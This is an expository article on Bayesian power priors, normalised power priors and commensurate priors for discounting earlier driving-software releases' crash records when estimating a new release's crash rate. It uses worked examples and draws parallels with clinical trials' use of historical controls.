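# Power priors and commensurate priors for discounting driving evidence from earlier releases

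## Why not simply count all the old miles, or none of them?

Power priors, commensurate priors and meta-analytic-predictive priors are statistical methods that let old data count for less than new data. Clinical statisticians developed them so that a new trial could use data from earlier trials without treating the old patients as equivalent to the new ones. Automated driving has a similar problem because companies replace the driving software every few weeks or months, so most of a fleet's recorded miles come from versions no longer in use. Each version put into the fleet (a release) may crash more or less often than the one before.

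The crashes and miles from earlier releases are the historical data, and borrowing means letting them influence the estimate for the current release. Crash rates also change for reasons other than the release, such as a new city or a new rule about which crashes to report. Even if those stay fixed and only the release changes, it is not obvious how much weight the old miles should get.

### Rare crashes, frequent releases

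In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to go about 275 million miles without killing anyone before their makers could claim a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

If the true death rate is a constant $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda m}$. For 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5% for a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers. Setting $e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda m \approx 3.0$, and dividing 3.0 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to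 about 435 million miles.

Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would support the matching claim about injuries. But no fleet stays injury-free for long, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating an injury rate to within 20% takes 125 million miles. Their hundred cars would cover about 2.5 million miles in six weeks. If a new release arrived every six weeks and reset the count to zero, no release would ever reach 125 million. Real fleets have since grown well past a hundred cars, which shortens the wait, but each release still starts with no miles.

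*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a fatal crash would force a redesign, which could make the fatality data obsolete.

### How a crash rate is updated

Injury crashes are frequent enough to work with. If a release has a true rate of $\lambda$ injury crashes per million miles and drives $m$ million miles, the number of crashes $x$ follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events:

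$$P(x \mid \lambda) = \frac{(\lambda m)^x e^{-\lambda m}}{x!}$$

With the count fixed and $\lambda$ unknown, this formula is the likelihood. The prior distribution describes what we knew about the rate beforehand, the likelihood summarises the new data, and Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior distribution, which describes our updated knowledge. These definitions come from a summary of FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, and apply directly here.

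The convenient prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, with a density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Statisticians call $\alpha$ the shape and $\beta$ the rate. The second name is unfortunate, since $\beta$ is not a crash rate; its unit here is a million miles. The mean is $\alpha/\beta$. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and dropping factors that do not involve $\lambda$, gives

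$$\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda} \times \lambda^{x}e^{-m\lambda} = \lambda^{(\alpha+x)-1}e^{-(\beta+m)\lambda}$$

which is another gamma distribution. The whole update amounts to adding the crashes to the shape and the miles to the rate. It follows that a gamma prior with shape 80 and rate 100 carries as much information as 80 crashes in 100 million miles.

Hypothetical release A drove 100 million miles and had 80 injury crashes, or 0.80 per million miles. Its replacement, release B, has driven 10 million miles so far. In one case B has had 8 injury crashes, which matches A's rate, and in the other it has had 16, which is twice A's rate. Statisticians call the second case prior-data conflict because the new data differ from what one would expect from the old data. The table gives the posterior mean of B's crash rate per million miles, with a 95% interval in brackets, starting from a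 vague prior whose shape and rate parameters are close to zero.

| Data counted | B has had 8 crashes | B has had 16 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| B's miles only | 0.80 (0.35 to 1.44) | 1.60 (0.91 to 2.47) |
| B's miles and all of A's | 0.80 (0.64 to 0.98) | 0.87 (0.71 to 1.06) |

Adding A's miles shrinks the interval to less than a third of its width when the releases agree, but it hides B's higher crash rate when they conflict. The pooled estimate of 0.87 is barely above A's rate, and the top of its interval, 1.06, is far below B's observed rate of 1.6. A release exactly as safe as A would have 16 or more crashes in 10 million miles about 0.8% of the time, so bad luck is a poor but possible explanation.

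Counting only B's miles is also a problem, because it leaves too little data to settle some safety questions. In a statement printed in Fortune (2016), Paddock, one of the RAND statisticians, said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That is right for deaths, since human drivers average about 0.11 deaths over that distance, but slightly too strong for injury crashes. Eight crashes in 10 million miles make a rate of 3 per million very implausible, but they can't distinguish a rate of 0.5 per million from 1.2, a difference that would matter to a regulator.

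### The two extreme positions

The argument for counting every old mile is that B usually runs on the same cars and sensors as A and keeps much of its code, so discarding 100 million miles over a modest revision looks wasteful. Full reuse is also the Bayesian default. As Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) note in *From priors to performance*, giving historical data full weight is ordinary sequential updating, with the old posterior serving as the new prior. Cumulative mileage totals in effect do the same without a formula. The Google record that Kalra and Paddock cite, 1.3 million miles and 11 crashes, combines all the software the cars ran from 2009 to 2015. But full reuse assumes a single constant crash rate, which suits an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions, not one that gets new software every month.

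Some safety engineers hold the opposite view, that test miles count only for the version that drove them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) take this position in a set of templates for safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify putting a system into service. They write that testing used to support a reliability claim must use the same version of the software. They consider models that extrapolate a trend in failures across versions, but conclude that such a trend is not enough on its own because reliability does not always improve, so every version needs some road testing. They are firmest about machine-learned components, where they think reusing data from earlier versions is likely to be infeasible because nobody can explain the models well enough. Retraining a neural network may change its behaviour in places no one thought to check, whereas an engineer can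 read a changed line of ordinary code and reason about what it affects.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a more recent work on robots that learn, similarly argues that a safeguard validated for one controller holds only for that controller. It adds that a net gain can hide cases that the previous version handled and the new one does not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an improved average to justify borrowing earlier data.

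A well-designed safety case can relax the strict view for some kinds of evidence. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case for perception components (the parts that detect pedestrians and other road users) in which retraining directly affects only one kind of claim, and developers can recheck that claim on the same stored test data. They can't recheck crash counts this way, because nobody can drive release B through the same hundred million miles of traffic that release A encountered.

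*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calls existing practice "all-or-nothing" and rejects both options. Reusing all the old evidence blindly risks overconfident claims, while discarding all of it wastes information and increases testing costs. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces the practice of discarding old evidence to standard statistical methods, which require the quantity being estimated to stay the same between the past data and the future use. It adds that repeating a large test campaign for each new version "seems unaffordable".

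A's record is some evidence about B, although the strict view is right that it guarantees nothing. Giving it zero weight would mean believing, on the day B shipped, that 0.8 and 80 crashes per million miles were about equally plausible for B, and whoever approved the release is very unlikely to have believed that. The natural compromise is to count a fraction of A's record. The power prior, the simplest of the borrowing methods, multiplies A's crashes and miles by a number between 0 and 1 before adding them to B's.

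Safety engineers have also tried a different compromise. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a pair of failure rates, one before a change and one after. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. In the 2026 paper's example, the software stays the same and the season changes. If the assessor is 90% sure that spring and summer are no worse than autumn and winter, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from autumn and winter replace about 120 from spring and summer.

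The 2022 paper describes how, under this kind of belief, more failure-free driving by the old version, A, *lowers* confidence in the new version, B, past a certain point. If an assessor is 90% sure that B is no worse than A, the least favourable prior puts the other 10% on the possibility that A is extremely safe and B is not. That possibility gains weight as A's failure-free record grows. The effect disappears if the assessor can claim the same 90% confidence whatever A's true failure rate is, but that is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence. A long clean record therefore helps only as far as the assessor can say how the two failure rates are related.

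### How medicine met the problem

A clinical trial compares patients on a new treatment with a control group, who typically get the standard treatment or a placebo. Recruiting controls is slow and expensive, and for rare diseases there may not be enough patients. Earlier trials often gave the same standard treatment to their controls, and in 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed adding those historical controls to the new ones. His method, as described in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021), centres the true average for the new trial's controls on a weighted sum of the old and new sample averages. The researcher sets the weights in advance according to how representative the old patients seem.

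Pocock also listed six conditions that a historical control group should meet. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) reproduces them. The table paraphrases each one and gives a driving equivalent.

| Pocock's condition | Driving equivalent | Does it hold between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| The old controls had a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one the new controls get | The same driving software | No, by definition |
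| They took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules | Recent miles, under the same limits on where and when the cars may drive | Usually, unless B starts on easier routes |
| The methods of evaluation are the same | The same definition of an injury crash and the same reporting rule | Yes, with reporting rules fixed |
| Important patient characteristics have a comparable distribution | The same mix of streets, traffic, hours and weather | Mostly, with the cities fixed; season and time of day need checking |
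| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | The same operator, vehicles and support staff | Usually |
| Nothing else suggests that results will differ | No known reason for B to crash more or less often than A | Often not, since a fix for some kind of crash may be the reason for the release |

Pocock's conditions are demanding even in medicine. Hatswell and colleagues find that historical data only occasionally meet them exactly. They accept simple pooling only when the old and new controls come from essentially the same study, which seldom happens, and they would discard the old data if the differences are irreconcilable. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* notes that Pocock meant his conditions for adding old patients to a randomised control group in the new trial, not for replacing that group. Applied to driving, his conditions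 would let A's miles supplement B's but not replace them.

Medical trials still borrow old data despite these problems. According to *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026), trials in several fields now use control groups that combine old and new patients, with support from regulators' guidance. The validity of these groups depends on exchangeability, which Hatswell and colleagues define as the old and new studies being, in effect, a random sample from one population of studies. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* warns that when old and new controls disagree, borrowing can bias estimates, produce more false positives and reduce the power to detect a real effect.

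The analogy with driving is weakest in the first and last rows of the table. A control treatment is supposed to stay the same, so if its results drift, perhaps because general care has improved, statisticians treat the drift as a nuisance and try to correct for it. A new driving release, however, is meant to change something. Exchangeability is also harder to believe, because each release is built on the last by people trying to lower the crash rate, so releases are not much like studies drawn at random from a population.

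Clinical trials borrow old data mainly for the control group and evaluate the new treatment on new patients, partly because earlier trials rarely tested exactly the same treatment. A fleet operator who adds A's miles to B's is instead borrowing data for the new product itself. If B is worse than A, adding the old miles lowers B's estimated crash rate, and the operator may declare that B meets a safety limit when it does not.

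## How does a power prior discount the miles of an earlier release?

The fraction of release A's crashes and miles that a power prior counts is the discount weight, $a_0$. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, defined the prior for any model that has a likelihood:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta), \qquad 0 \le a_0 \le 1$$

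Here $\theta$ is the unknown quantity, $D_0$ the historical data and $L(\theta \mid D_0)$ their likelihood. The initial prior, $\pi_0(\theta)$, describes what the analyst believed before seeing the historical data and is usually vague. Setting $a_0 = 0$ makes the likelihood constant, so the historical data have no effect, while $a_0 = 1$ counts every old observation in full. Larger values are mathematically possible, but *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* rules them out because weighting old data more than new generally makes no sense.

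Ibrahim and Chen had in mind cancer and AIDS trials, where the treatment is often a slight modification of one in an earlier trial. A software release is more like a slightly modified treatment than an unchanged control treatment.

### The formula for crash counts

If A had $x_0$ crashes in $m_0$ million miles, its likelihood is proportional to $\lambda^{x_0}e^{-m_0\lambda}$. Raising this to the power $a_0$ gives $\lambda^{a_0x_0}e^{-a_0m_0\lambda}$, which is the likelihood of a smaller record with $a_0x_0$ crashes in $a_0m_0$ million miles. Combining it with a gamma initial prior (shape $\alpha$, rate $\beta$) and with B's $x$ crashes in $m$ million miles gives the posterior

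$$\lambda \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha + a_0x_0 + x,\ \ \beta + a_0m_0 + m)$$

The borrowed crash count, $a_0x_0$, is how many crashes' worth of information A still contributes. Chen and colleagues give the equivalent rule for trials, where $n_0$ patients from an earlier trial count as roughly $a_0n_0$ new ones.

In the running example, A had 80 injury crashes in 100 million miles and B has driven 10 million. The table uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, a common vague prior that adds half a crash and no miles. Each cell gives the posterior mean, standard deviation (SD) and 95% interval for B's crash rate per million miles.

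| $a_0$ | Borrowed from A | B has had 8 crashes | B has had 16 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.85, SD 0.29 (0.38 to 1.51) | 1.65, SD 0.41 (0.95 to 2.54) |
| 0.1 | 8 crashes, 10 million miles | 0.83, SD 0.20 (0.48 to 1.27) | 1.23, SD 0.25 (0.79 to 1.76) |
| 0.5 | 40 crashes, 50 million miles | 0.81, SD 0.12 (0.60 to 1.05) | 0.94, SD 0.13 (0.71 to 1.20) |
| 1 | 80 crashes, 100 million miles | 0.80, SD 0.09 (0.65 to 0.98) | 0.88, SD 0.09 (0.71 to 1.06) |

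With 8 crashes the choice of $a_0$ hardly affects the estimate, but with 16 it moves the estimate from 1.65 to 0.88.

The earlier release's influence on the estimate depends on the ratio of $a_0m_0$ to $m$. A drove ten times as far as B, so a weight of 0.1 borrows as many miles as B has driven in total, and the estimate is about halfway between A's rate of 0.80 and B's observed 1.60. A weight that would be modest between two trials of similar size can therefore outweigh a new release's own data in its first weeks. The same weight matters less as B drives more. After 100 million miles of B, the 10 million borrowed miles would make up only about a tenth of the total.

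Suppose a regulator wanted the top of the interval to lie below 1.25 crashes per million miles. B would fail at $a_0 = 0.1$ and pass at $a_0 = 0.5$, and this is true whether it has had 8 crashes or 16. In this example the discount decides the verdict and a doubling of B's crash rate does not. (How often borrowing passes a release that is less safe is the subject of a later section.)

Discounting also widens the prior without changing its mean. If we leave out the small initial prior, the mean of A's discounted record is $x_0/m_0 = 0.80$ for any $a_0$, while its standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{a_0}$. At $a_0 = 0.1$ the standard deviation is 0.28, compared with 0.09 without discounting. An analyst can therefore use a power prior to express doubt about whether A's record applies to B, but needs a different prior to express the belief that B is probably better, which is usually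 why a company ships B.

### Deaths

The arithmetic is simpler for deaths because the old record may contain none. Suppose A drove 200 million miles without a death and the analyst sets $a_0 = 0.3$. A then contributes zero deaths in 60 million miles. This reduces Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million death-free miles to 215 million for B, which shortens the driving time for their fleet of a hundred cars by about 2.7 years. Each additional 0.1 on $a_0$ reduces the requirement by another 20 million miles.

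That calculation assumes a flat initial prior ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), which reproduces the 275 million exactly. The prior in the table above, with $\alpha = 0.5$, looks just as vague, but it favours rates near zero. With no deaths on record, it would cut the requirement to about 176 million miles before B borrowed anything from A. That reduction of 99 million miles is larger than the 60 million that A's record supplies. With 80 crashes on record, the difference of 0.5 in $\alpha$ would hardly matter.

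### Several earlier releases

A fleet's history usually covers many releases, and Ibrahim and Chen's definition extends to them by giving each historical data set $k$ its own weight $a_{0k}$. For crash counts the posterior becomes

$$\text{Gamma}\Big(\alpha + \sum_k a_{0k}x_{0k} + x,\ \ \beta + \sum_k a_{0k}m_{0k} + m\Big)$$

Say an older release, Z, drove 50 million miles before A and had 60 crashes. With weights of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for Z, B borrows 24 + 6 = 30 crashes and 30 + 5 = 35 million miles. The formula doesn't constrain how the weights relate to one another, so Z could get more weight than A if Z's behaviour was closer to B's.

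Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, suggest splitting data collected over a long period into several homogeneous sets. If a fleet logs the software version with every mile, its data are already split this way by version.

Ye and colleagues also describe partial borrowing, in which the old data inform only the parameters that the old and new studies share. This suits releases that change one thing. Suppose 20 of A's 80 crashes happened on unprotected left turns and B has new code for those turns. An analyst could count left-turn crashes separately, borrowing half of A's record for the other crashes and none of it for left turns. If 2 of B's 8 crashes happened on those turns, the estimated total rate is still about 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The standard deviation would be 0.12 if the analyst borrowed half of A's record for all crashes,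 and 0.28 if they borrowed none of it. It is hard to justify assuming that the new code doesn't affect other crashes, since a car that hesitates more at left turns may get hit from behind more often.

### Fixing the weight in advance

According to Chen and Lu's *On the Computation of Normalized Power Priors* (2026), analysts frequently fix $a_0$ at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5. This is easy to implement and explain, and for a safety decision it has the advantage that nobody can adjust the discount after seeing B's crashes. But these values are conventions and aren't based on anything about A or B.

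A theorem seems to offer more support than this. As Shen, Carvalho and colleagues recount in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2024), Ibrahim and others proved in 2003 that the power prior is optimal in a particular sense. Take two posteriors for B's crash rate, $p_{\text{none}}$ from ignoring A and $p_{\text{all}}$ from pooling everything, and look for a compromise distribution $g$ that stays close to both. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The $g$ that minimises

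$$(1-a_0)\,\text{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\text{none}}) + a_0\,\text{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\text{all}})$$

is exactly the posterior that a power prior with weight $a_0$ produces. To see why, note that the minimiser of such a weighted sum is the weighted geometric mean, $p_{\text{none}}^{1-a_0}\,p_{\text{all}}^{a_0}$. Both posteriors contain B's likelihood and the initial prior, so those keep a power of 1, and only the pooled one contains A's likelihood, which therefore ends up with the power $a_0$.

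The criterion takes $a_0$ as an input, so the theorem doesn't help choose it. The theorem holds equally for $a_0 = 0.05$ and $a_0 = 0.95$, even when B crashes twice as often as A. It shows that the power prior is a good way to compromise between ignoring A and pooling it, once the analyst has decided how far to compromise. Ye and colleagues prove a matching result for an unknown $a_0$ by averaging the criterion over a distribution for it, but the analyst has to supply that distribution.

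### Letting the crash counts choose

An analyst can avoid picking a number by treating $a_0$ as another unknown, with a prior that the data update. Ibrahim and Chen also proposed this, multiplying the power prior by a prior $\pi(a_0)$. This is normally a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 that includes the uniform.

Their AIDS example suggests that something was wrong. They analysed a trial of the drug zidovudine in 183 patients with hereditary clotting disorders, borrowing from an earlier trial of the same drug in 823 patients. With a prior on $a_0$ centred on 0.50, the posterior mean of $a_0$ was 0.02, so the analysis discarded nearly all of the old trial. They needed a prior with a mean of 0.99 to get a posterior mean of 0.53, and that was the only prior under which the 95% interval for the treatment effect excluded zero. They advised always running several analyses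 with different priors, including some that give the old data little weight.

Ye and colleagues explain that the fault arises because the area under the curve $L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\pi_0(\theta)$, written $C(a_0)$, changes with $a_0$. If the analyst ignores this, the effective prior on $a_0$ becomes $\pi(a_0)\,C(a_0)$ as soon as A's data arrive. The analyst's opinion about how well A predicts B would then change before B had driven at all, even though A's crashes alone contain no information about how B differs from A.

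The area also depends on how an analyst records A's history. One analyst might enter it as a single total of 80 crashes in 100 million miles, and another as 100 separate counts, one for each million miles. The two entries are equivalent for estimating a constant crash rate. But any particular sequence of 100 counts is very roughly $10^{50}$ times less probable than a total of 80, and raising such a tiny likelihood to a power near zero makes it much larger, so the uncorrected method heavily favours those powers. With a uniform prior on $a_0$ and 8 crashes for B, it gives a mean $a_0$ of about 0.2 from the total and less than 0.01 from the separate counts.

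The remedy is to divide by the area, which gives the normalised power prior:

$$\pi(\theta, a_0 \mid D_0) = \frac{L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)}{C(a_0)}\,\pi(a_0), \qquad C(a_0) = \int L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)\,d\theta$$

With the normalising constant included, any constant multiplying the likelihood cancels, and A's data do not change the analyst's prior on $a_0$. *On the normalized power prior* (De Carvalho and Ibrahim, 2020) shows the size of this correction for yes-or-no outcomes. When the old and new data sets were identical, with 20 successes in 100 trials each, the posterior mean of $a_0$ was 0.02 without the normalising constant and 0.57 with it. With 200 successes in 1,000 trials each, the means were 0.00 and 0.57. When the old data had half the success rate of the new, at 1,000 trials each, the posterior mean with the normalising constant was 0.05.

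In most models $C(a_0)$ has no closed formula, so analysts have to estimate it numerically. In a regression example from Chen and Lu, the estimate was too low at large $a_0$. Because $C(a_0)$ is in the denominator, this error pushed the posterior towards large $a_0$, and the analysis borrowed too much. Poisson crash counts with a gamma prior avoid the problem, since de Carvalho and Ibrahim give a closed formula for that case. A fleet operator who adds road type, weather and time of day to the model can no longer use that formula and has to check the approximation.

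### What 8 or 16 crashes reveal about the weight

With the constant in place, the data inform $a_0$ only through how well each value would have predicted B's crash count. Averaging B's Poisson distribution over A's discounted gamma prior gives a negative binomial distribution, a count distribution with more spread than the Poisson. Writing $s = \alpha + a_0x_0$ and $t = \beta + a_0m_0$ for the discounted shape and rate,

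$$P(x \mid a_0) = \frac{\Gamma(s+x)}{\Gamma(s)\,x!}\left(\frac{t}{t+m}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{m}{t+m}\right)^{x}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood of $a_0$. Multiplying it by the prior on $a_0$ and rescaling gives the posterior. The next table starts from a uniform prior, which *Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024) describes as the commonly recommended default.

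| | Before B drives | B has had 8 crashes | B has had 16 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $a_0$ | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Probability that $a_0$ exceeds 0.5 | 50% | 54% | 34% |
| Best-fitting $a_0$ | none | 1 | about 0.02 |
| Mean crash rate for B, averaged over $a_0$ | | 0.81 | 1.08 |

Neither result changes the weight much. A perfect match raises its mean by 0.03, and a doubled crash rate lowers it by 0.12. In the second case, the estimate for B is 1.08 crashes per million miles, about what a fixed weight of 0.2 would give and far below the 1.6 that B has recorded.

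At $a_0 = 1$, the prior predicts about 8 crashes and gives 16 a probability of 0.006. Small weights don't predict 16 crashes well either, because as $a_0$ shrinks, the prior spreads over a wider range of rates and gives less probability to any one count. The probability of 16 crashes peaks at only 0.027, near $a_0 = 0.02$. This is about 4.4 times the probability at $a_0 = 1$, which is only modest evidence for nearly ignoring A over fully trusting it, even though an engineer would want to know quickly if A's record should be discounted.

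With $\beta = 0$, the initial prior also excludes the option of borrowing nothing from A, regardless of the data from B. This happens because the prior at $a_0 = 0$ spreads over an infinite range and gives every count a probability of zero. Shen and colleagues cite a general warning that vague priors that do not integrate to a finite total can rule out weights close to zero. The initial prior needs a finite total if the data are to be able to reject A completely.

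### Why agreement never earns full weight

More driving can push the posterior of $a_0$ toward 0 when the two releases differ, but it cannot concentrate the posterior at 1 when they match. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the new data mirror the old data perfectly and both data sets grow without limit. They proved, exactly for normal data and approximately for yes-or-no data, that if the prior on $a_0$ is a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $q$, the posterior can at best become a beta distribution with parameters $p + \tfrac12$ and $q$. For a uniform prior, that raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.6 at most.

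They illustrate this with two trials that compared the drugs fidaxomicin and vancomycin for a type of infectious diarrhoea. The trials found nearly identical risk ratios, 1.16 and 1.17, yet the posterior of $a_0$ hardly differed from the uniform prior.

Shen and colleagues extended the proof to a broader class of models that includes the Poisson. If the old record is $r$ times as large as the new one and the averages agree exactly, the posterior density of $a_0$ approaches

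$$\pi(a_0)\sqrt{\frac{r\,a_0}{r\,a_0 + 1}}$$

up to a constant. In the running example $r$ is 10, and the formula gives a mean of 0.53, the same as the table. B's 8 crashes have therefore already taken the weight as far as perfect agreement can take it. Both fleets could drive a thousand times further at the same rates and the mean would stay at 0.53. A release in its first days is worse off still, because $r$ is then larger and the square root is nearly flat. At $r = 100$ the limit is 0.51.

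Shen and colleagues also proved that if the two rates differ by any fixed amount, $a_0$ goes all the way to zero as the data grow. If A and B each drove ten times as far and B's rate remained double A's, the mean of $a_0$ would fall below 0.01. B would then have had 160 crashes, enough to estimate its rate without A's data.

Ye and colleagues show that when the two data sets differ negligibly, the most probable value of $a_0$ is close to 1, provided the prior does not favour small weights. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the peak can be slight. With 8 crashes, the density in the example peaks at $a_0 = 1$ but is only 4% higher there than at 0.5. An analyst who reports only the peak would say the data support full borrowing, even though the whole distribution gives almost no support for any particular weight.

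Pawel and colleagues suggest an intuition for the ceiling. The weight describes how much one data set differs from another, and two data sets supply only one difference, however many patients each contains. For normal data with a fixed weight, each value of $a_0$ corresponds exactly to a particular variance between studies (the next section works out the equivalent for crash rates). So even if A has a hundred million miles, enough to estimate its own crash rate well, we learn very little from them about how much crash rates tend to change from one release to the next.

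### Ways around the ceiling

An analyst can replace the uniform prior on $a_0$ with one designed for the purpose. In the method of Shen and colleagues, the analyst describes two situations, one in which the old and new data agree and one in which they differ by the largest amount the analyst would tolerate, and states what the posterior of $a_0$ should look like in each. A computer then searches for the beta prior that comes closest to producing both posteriors, or for the one that gives the smallest average error in the final estimate. The resulting priors are often quite different from the uniform. *Eliciting prior information from clinical trials via calibrated Bayes factor* (2024) has a similar aim but chooses the prior with a Bayes factor, a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predict the data.

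These tuned priors respond more usefully than a uniform one, though much of the response depends on the analyst's choices. For a driving release, someone must decide how large a rise in the crash rate would make A's record unusable. That is a better question than what $a_0$ should be, because an engineer or a regulator can at least debate it in crashes per million miles.

Empirical Bayes methods set $a_0$ to its best-fitting value instead of giving it a prior. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (Gravestock and Held, 2017) does this with a separate weight for each historical study, and Pawel and colleagues recommend the approach as pragmatic because it allows complete pooling. In the running example, it borrows all of the earlier miles when B has had 8 crashes and almost none when B has had 16, as most people would want. Between those counts, the weight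 can change sharply. It is still 1 with 10 crashes but about 0.13 with 12, so two more crashes, which could easily happen by chance, would cut the borrowed distance from 100 million miles to about 13 million. The method also treats the chosen weight as known, so the final interval ignores the uncertainty about it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PPD-CPP*, also object that vague priors discount consistent data too heavily. They set $a_0$ from a direct measure of agreement. Their method uses the old data to predict new observations, then calculates how often a predicted value is more plausible under the old data than the observed value. For normally distributed data, this proportion tends to one half when the two data sets agree and to 1 as their averages move apart. A fixed curve converts the distance from one half into a weight. They worked out the theory for normal data and say the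 idea extends to counts. The method still measures agreement in outcomes, so for a fleet it would need enough crashes to compare.

An analyst with several earlier releases can also link the releases' weights. The adapted normalised power prior does this and gives the same results as a hierarchical model, in which each data set has its own true rate and the rates vary around a common average. The analyst puts a prior on the variance between data sets, which determines the prior on the weights. Using several releases addresses Pawel and colleagues' point that two data sets supply only one difference, because a history of ten releases contains much more information about how far rates vary. The method can't help an operator whose only usable history is A.

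### No crashes in either release

All of these methods struggle when the outcome is very rare. Take some serious type of crash that neither release has had, in A's 100 million miles or in B's 10 million. With no events on record the initial prior needs a finite total, so let it be a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 1, worth one crash in a million miles. The marginal likelihood then reduces to

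$$P(0 \mid a_0) = \frac{1 + 100\,a_0}{11 + 100\,a_0}$$

This is 0.910 at $a_0 = 1$ and 0.836 at $a_0 = 0.5$, a ratio of only 1.09. Updating a uniform prior on $a_0$ moves its mean from 0.50 to 0.55. Larger weights are slightly favored because borrowing more of A's clean record makes a clean record for B more probable. The same preference would appear for any release that had not yet crashed, including a bad one.

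Suppose A drove 200 million miles without a death, B has driven 10 million without one, and the initial prior is worth one death in 100 million miles. The marginal likelihood at $a_0 = 1$ is then only 1.03 times that at $a_0 = 0.3$. A's record counts as 200 million miles at the first weight and 60 million at the second, but B's record provides almost no evidence for choosing between them. Even if B were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would have about a one-in-three chance of completing its first 10 million miles without a death. From this record, an empirical Bayes analysis would set $a_0$ to 1 and credit B with all of A's miles.

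## How does a commensurate prior tie a new release's crash rate to the old one?

A commensurate prior gives releases A and B separate true crash rates, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, and describes how far apart they are likely to be. A power prior instead assumes that both releases share one rate, and its discount weight expresses how far the analyst trusts A's record as evidence about that rate. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) describes commensurate priors as modeling the similarity between the two rates directly and power priors as discounting the old data. Separate rates are the more natural starting point because hardly any engineer believes that a new release crashes at exactly the old rate.

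For crash counts the model is

$$x_0 \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_A m_0), \qquad x \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_B m), \qquad \log\lambda_B \sim \text{Normal}(\log\lambda_A,\ \sigma^2)$$

The between-release spread, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the difference in log crash rate. On the log scale, a doubling and a halving are changes of equal size. If A's true rate is 0.80 injury crashes per million miles, a spread of 0.2 gives B's rate a 95% chance of lying between 0.54 and 1.18. A safety team can debate that range using what it knows about the new software, which is much harder to do with a claim that $a_0$ should be 0.3.

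The idea behind the commensurate prior predates the name. *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, by van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues, describes Pocock's 1976 method as the commensurate prior for a single old trial, where the researcher chooses $\sigma$ in advance.

### The running example

Treating the log rates as normally distributed simplifies the arithmetic. A count of $x$ crashes has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{x}$, so its logarithm has a variance of about $1/x$. The estimate of $\log\lambda_A$ from A's 80 crashes therefore has variance 1/80. Using that estimate for B adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance, because B's rate may differ from A's. If B has had 16 crashes, the estimate from its own record has variance 1/16.

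The best estimate weights each source by one over its variance. With $\sigma = 0.2$, A's weight is $1/(0.0125 + 0.04) = 19.0$ and B's is 16, so B's record gets 46% of the total weight. B's observed rate is twice A's rate of 0.80, so the estimate is $0.80 \times 2^{0.46} = 1.10$ crashes per million miles. The table repeats this for other values of $\sigma$, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| $\sigma$ | Likely range for B's rate if A's is 0.80 | B has had 8 crashes | B has had 16 crashes |
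|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same rate) | 0.80 exactly | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.99) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.10) |
| 0.1 | 0.66 to 0.97 | 0.80 (0.61 to 1.05) | 0.96 (0.75 to 1.24) |
| 0.2 | 0.54 to 1.18 | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) | 1.10 (0.79 to 1.53) |
| 0.5 | 0.30 to 2.13 | 0.80 (0.45 to 1.42) | 1.40 (0.90 to 2.18) |
| Very large | anything | 0.80 (0.40 to 1.60) | 1.60 (0.98 to 2.61) |

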